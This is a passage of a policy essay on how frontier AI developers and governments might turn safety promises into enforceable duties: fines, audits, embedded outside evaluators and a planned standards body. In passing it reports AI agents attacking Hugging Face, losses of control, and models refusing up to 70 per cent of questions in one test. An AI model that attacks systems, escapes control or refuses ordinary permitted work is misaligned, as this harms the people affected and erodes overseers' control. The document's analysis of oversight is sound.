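The principles leave limits on the most dangerous capabilities to international agreement, calling for red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission and attacks on critical systems. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

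### Turning a promise into a duty

A legislature can make a voluntary promise enforceable without writing its own safety standard. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much like the one the Seoul commitments asked for. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publicly explain any important change to their frameworks.

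| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency law | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Illinois's audit law | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Audits begin in 2028 | Set by state law |
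| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

The American fines are small for such large companies. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about every 26 minutes. If skipping a promised test let that developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $50 million, and officials discovered half of all such breaches, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

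California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. A statement that a company may consider further testing where appropriate is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for three weeks. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. The duty to explain changes may discourage a company from openly weakening its framework, but it does not address a framework that was vague from the start.

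These laws could still help developers that want to be careful. Even with modest fines, published frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits would give each developer some of the assurance it needs in a stag hunt that the others are being careful too. Illinois's audits may therefore do more for a common standard than California's penalties, but only if someone outside the company sees the results. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan bills in Congress that would add audits, pre-release tests and powers to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law by late November 2026.

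Older laws against deceiving customers can apply to promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public claims mislead consumers about something that matters to them. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement became a formal order the next year. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating that order.

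An AI developer that advertised independent audits and had none could face a similar case, but the process is slow because a first breach usually leads to an order and only a second one to a heavy fine. The law also deals much better with false statements of fact than with unmet aims. The statement "We have hired an auditor" is either true or false, but a company that said it would "aim" to hold a board meeting has deceived nobody if the meeting never takes place. Officials who want enforceable promises should therefore ask companies to state what they have done.

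### Market access as leverage

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate, but their citizens and businesses buy frontier AI products. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU use their combined markets as leverage. A company could sell there only if it had tested its models before release and passed independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents.

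The number of participating governments matters, just as the number of participating developers does. Suppose that the required tests would cost a developer $300 million a year and that it makes $100 million a year in profit from each of five countries. The developer would do better to leave the market if only one country demanded the tests, but it would pay for them if four did, because leaving all four would cost it $400 million. A government could therefore write a participation threshold into its law, so that the requirement took effect only once enough other countries had adopted it. This would reduce the risk of losing access to the best models without getting them tested.

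But once four governments had made the company test its models, the fifth could get the tested models without risking anything. A government might also drop out because its businesses wanted a new model immediately, or because it feared American retaliation. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

Companies have been willing to hold products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because it found the regulation there too unpredictable. But few developers can abandon the EU market altogether, and most of the large ones signed its code. This suggests the proposal could work for a group of countries about as rich as the EU, provided the tests were not much more expensive than what the code already requires.

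Market access would give governments leverage only over what companies sell. A developer could comply fully while using a far more dangerous model internally. To cover that model, governments would have to set conditions for the whole company, such as inspection of its internal systems, and a company might well leave a market rather than accept them.

### Who checks the promises

A promise to a government is worth more if the government can check whether the company is keeping it. In the United States, that job would naturally fall to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the former US AI Safety Institute, which the administration has renamed twice.

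The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would be less than $1.7 million for each of the Accord's six signatories, and the centre has other work to do. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been running it since. OpenAI itself has asked for the centre to get more money and support.

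Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not follow every step can miss a serious mistake. Checking each step takes more staff and closer access to the company's systems, which a small centre will struggle to get.

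There is less evidence about the centre's independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has yet shown that the White House changed a finding.

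The centre has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. For a common standard, this may matter more than whom the centre reports to. An official who tests Anthropic's model in secret can warn the president about it, but OpenAI learns nothing about whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Each company then has to guess what its rivals are doing, as it would if there were no centre, however well funded the centre is.

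The Accord relies instead on auditors hired by the companies, so its signatories might see less need for the government's testers. But a company can limit what a private evaluator sees, or stop using it. It can do the same to a government tester with no legal right of access, and CAISI has relied on voluntary agreements. The British institute has much more money but even less power over American companies, since it needs their permission to test models before release. A law that gave either body a right to inspect would remove this dependence, and wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage to its American rivals if it applied to all of them.

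## Public offers, matched pledges and the plan for a standards body in 2026

Frontier developers began cooperating on safety before any of them publicly offered to slow down. Four of them founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. The Forum also publishes guidance on safety testing, but it cannot make a member delay a model, so a company gives up little by joining.

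In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, without an intermediary and with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models avoided false answers partly by refusing up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, but still allowed access for safety tests. The tests covered only models that had already been released, so neither company learned what the other was about to release.

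### How Anthropic's promise became an offer

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out those safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer hold back alone unless it had a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which is the same fear of acting alone that discourages cooperation in the stag hunt.

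In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was close to a conditional commitment, but Anthropic did not say which developers had to join, by what date, or who would verify the slowdown. If its rivals made the same promise, each could wait for the others, and nobody would have to slow down.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools would let developers slow down together, and no single employer could provide them.

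### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he did not call for a halt. His two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research.

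Amodei proposed three steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer separately | Gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government help | Agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
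| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Try to extend the limits worldwide |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei argued that voluntary work on common standards would go better once permanent evaluators could verify what each company did. The evaluators would therefore give each developer a way to know whether the others had slowed down, which the June offer lacked.

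The announcement resembled the opening move in Osgood's GRIT, since Anthropic announced a step, promised to take it alone and invited others to follow. The step was also a small one, because admitting evaluators does not slow development much. A rival that matched it would show that it was willing to admit evaluators, but not necessarily to slow down.

In reply, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk replied "Dario is right" but did not outline any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Holding back releases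 would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He remained chair of Google DeepMind, but his support did not commit Google to a slower schedule. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the slowdown.

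A company may also copy a rival's safety practice to attract staff. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

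If job candidates care about a safety rule, it could spread among developers without any agreement. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. He also objects that Anthropic stays near the front of the race to keep its influence, which encourages its rivals to go faster. Recruits seem more likely to help spread a testing practice than to make a company accept a long delay.

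### What the evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also miss risks that depend on how a company supervises a model it uses internally. Evaluators can study these risks only with access to the company's systems and records.

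Evaluators also need to be free to publish their findings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account of its June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers published. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

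Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms differ widely:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
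| SecureBio at Anthropic | It reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | It needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people have four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | It examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | It can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |
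| Transluce at OpenAI | It has six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | It controls its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | It studies the inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights than METR. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is at an early stage, and Hugging Face is still in talks. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

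OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

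One of the two is Apollo Research, which must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the pilot. Disclosing a refusal would alert other developers to a gap in the evidence but would not tell them what OpenAI had withheld.

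OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to that expectation.

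In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily admitted credible evaluators but says the company has not kept Altman's promise. He describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

It is hard to tell how much of this programme is a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Reuters reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California also sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged losses of control. OpenAI might have let evaluators in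 even without Amodei's essay, so the episode is weak evidence that developers will match each other's steps without outside pressure.

The companies also never agreed on what "employee-like access" meant, much as the United States and Russia never agreed on the meaning of "central storage". Evaluators have started to spell out terms of access. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, a developer could compare its rivals' access terms without negotiating with them.

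### The first findings

In November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The 11-week investigation began before Amodei's pledge and is separate from the embedded evaluators, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It still gives some idea of what deep access can produce.

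METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on a combined measure of test scores. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure is weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

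METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it limits what any published audit can do for a safety standard, because the evidence that would reassure a rival might also help that rival speed up its own development.

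METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed approval for its conclusions might not have been able to publish this.

Verification does not always increase trust. OpenAI now has independent evidence that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed over a period that ended with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slowdown. Much of that progress came before the essay, so it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. But a rival unsure whether to slow down could take the evidence as a reason not to.

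METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings it closer to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. It could compare the two companies without showing either the other's secrets. But the announced terms do not authorize METR to order a pause or to warn one company that the other has failed a test. METR also has much less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so any comparison would be uneven.

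### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies had been discussing a common standard before they exchanged promises in public. A working group reportedly began meeting in July, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were in talks before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. When Amodei and Altman made their public exchange, their companies could therefore also communicate privately.

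Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the name "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" is tentative and that the working group has considered several well-known people as chief executive. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and Stan could not independently verify the report.

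The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to the same report. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the body or settled the questions about membership and enforcement.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its powers rest on a law that Congress passed in the 1930s and later strengthened. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join, and a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because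 expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business before the review.

A private standards authority for AI would have no such power. An expelled developer could keep training and selling models, and would lose only whatever reputation it gained from membership. Developers could also decline to join, so the authority would have the least influence over those that most needed restraint.

Members could put more pressure on outsiders by refusing to do business with them, but this would be legally risky. Google rents computing power to other companies, so if it cut off a developer that refused to join, it might be shutting out a competitor. In 1963 the Supreme Court found that the New York Stock Exchange had broken antitrust law by making its members cut their private telephone connections to two non-member brokers. The Exchange had not given the brokers an explanation or a hearing.

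The authority could instead require a deposit from each member and keep it if the member broke the rules. A state could also write the authority's standards into law, as many states did with the fire association's electrical code. This would bind nonmembers too, but lawmakers would have to make sure that three leading companies had not written a rule that mainly suited themselves.

### The case for staying out

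Zuckerberg argues, plausibly, that each developer already has reason to be careful. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without waiting for a rival to do the same. California's lawsuit could make such accidents expensive. If customers and courts punish carelessness enough, a common standard would add meetings and paperwork without making models much safer. A company acting alone can also choose tests that suit its models and revise those tests quickly.

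Events in 2026 also provide evidence against his view. OpenAI slowed down only after the attack, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause because its rivals might not. Self-interest also works best at preventing harms that customers can trace to a company and courts can make it pay for, and a catastrophe may not be that kind of harm. Amodei argues that commercial competition can produce a "race to the bottom", and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf (2026) agrees.

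But Karpf opposes letting the AI industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public, so it has a commercial interest in how fast its rivals are allowed to move. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI. A law that bound every developer would answer their objection, but not Zuckerberg's.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have another reason to be cautious, because a standard written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might require them to monitor every user or withdraw every copy. Meta has released open models for years, so it could be unable to comply with a rule that its rivals already meet.

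The leading companies could reply that an open model needs stricter testing before release because nobody can recall it afterwards. This justifies more testing, but not requiring methods that only a closed developer can use. A fairer standard would list the dangerous abilities a model must not have, even after a user removes its safeguards, and let each developer decide how to meet that requirement. Mistral, which also releases open models, has signed the Paris declaration. Open-model developers can evidently accept some common rules, although the declaration's loose wording made that easier.

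### A standard without Meta or Chinese developers

The effect of a standard that only some developers adopt depends on whether it requires testing or a slowdown. A testing rule for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cover many of the most capable models. Alberto thinks other developers will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the signatories' tests would usually reveal a dangerous capability before a holdout's model had it, which would give governments some time to prepare, but the rule would not make the holdout's model any safer.

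A slowdown is much more sensitive to holdouts. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of the best outsider and halve their speed. The outsider catches up after a year, when the signatories have made six months of progress instead of 12, so safety researchers have gained six months. If the signatories cut their speed by only a quarter, the outsider needs two years to catch up, but the gain is still six months.

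The time the signatories gain before an outsider overtakes them equals their lead, however sharply they slow down. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead of at least a year, unless the outsiders slowed down too. Outsiders might do so without agreeing to anything if they depended on copying the leaders' methods. But a company that had been falling behind might invest more once it saw a chance to win.

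This helps explain why Amodei calls for a slowdown while also supporting restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions could give developers in democratic countries more time by lengthening their lead, but they also make China less likely to accept the third step. Alberto reports that *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese developers do not all oppose safety promises. Zhipu AI accepted the Seoul commitments, although these did not involve staying behind in AI development.

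Meta may be easier to bring under the standard. Like the planned authority's three founders, it has agreed under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor. If the authority certified auditors, Meta could choose one without joining a body run by its rivals, and the auditor could apply the same tests at Meta as at OpenAI. Much of the standard would then apply to Meta without any agreement on speed, but only if Meta chose a certified auditor and gave it enough access to do the audit.
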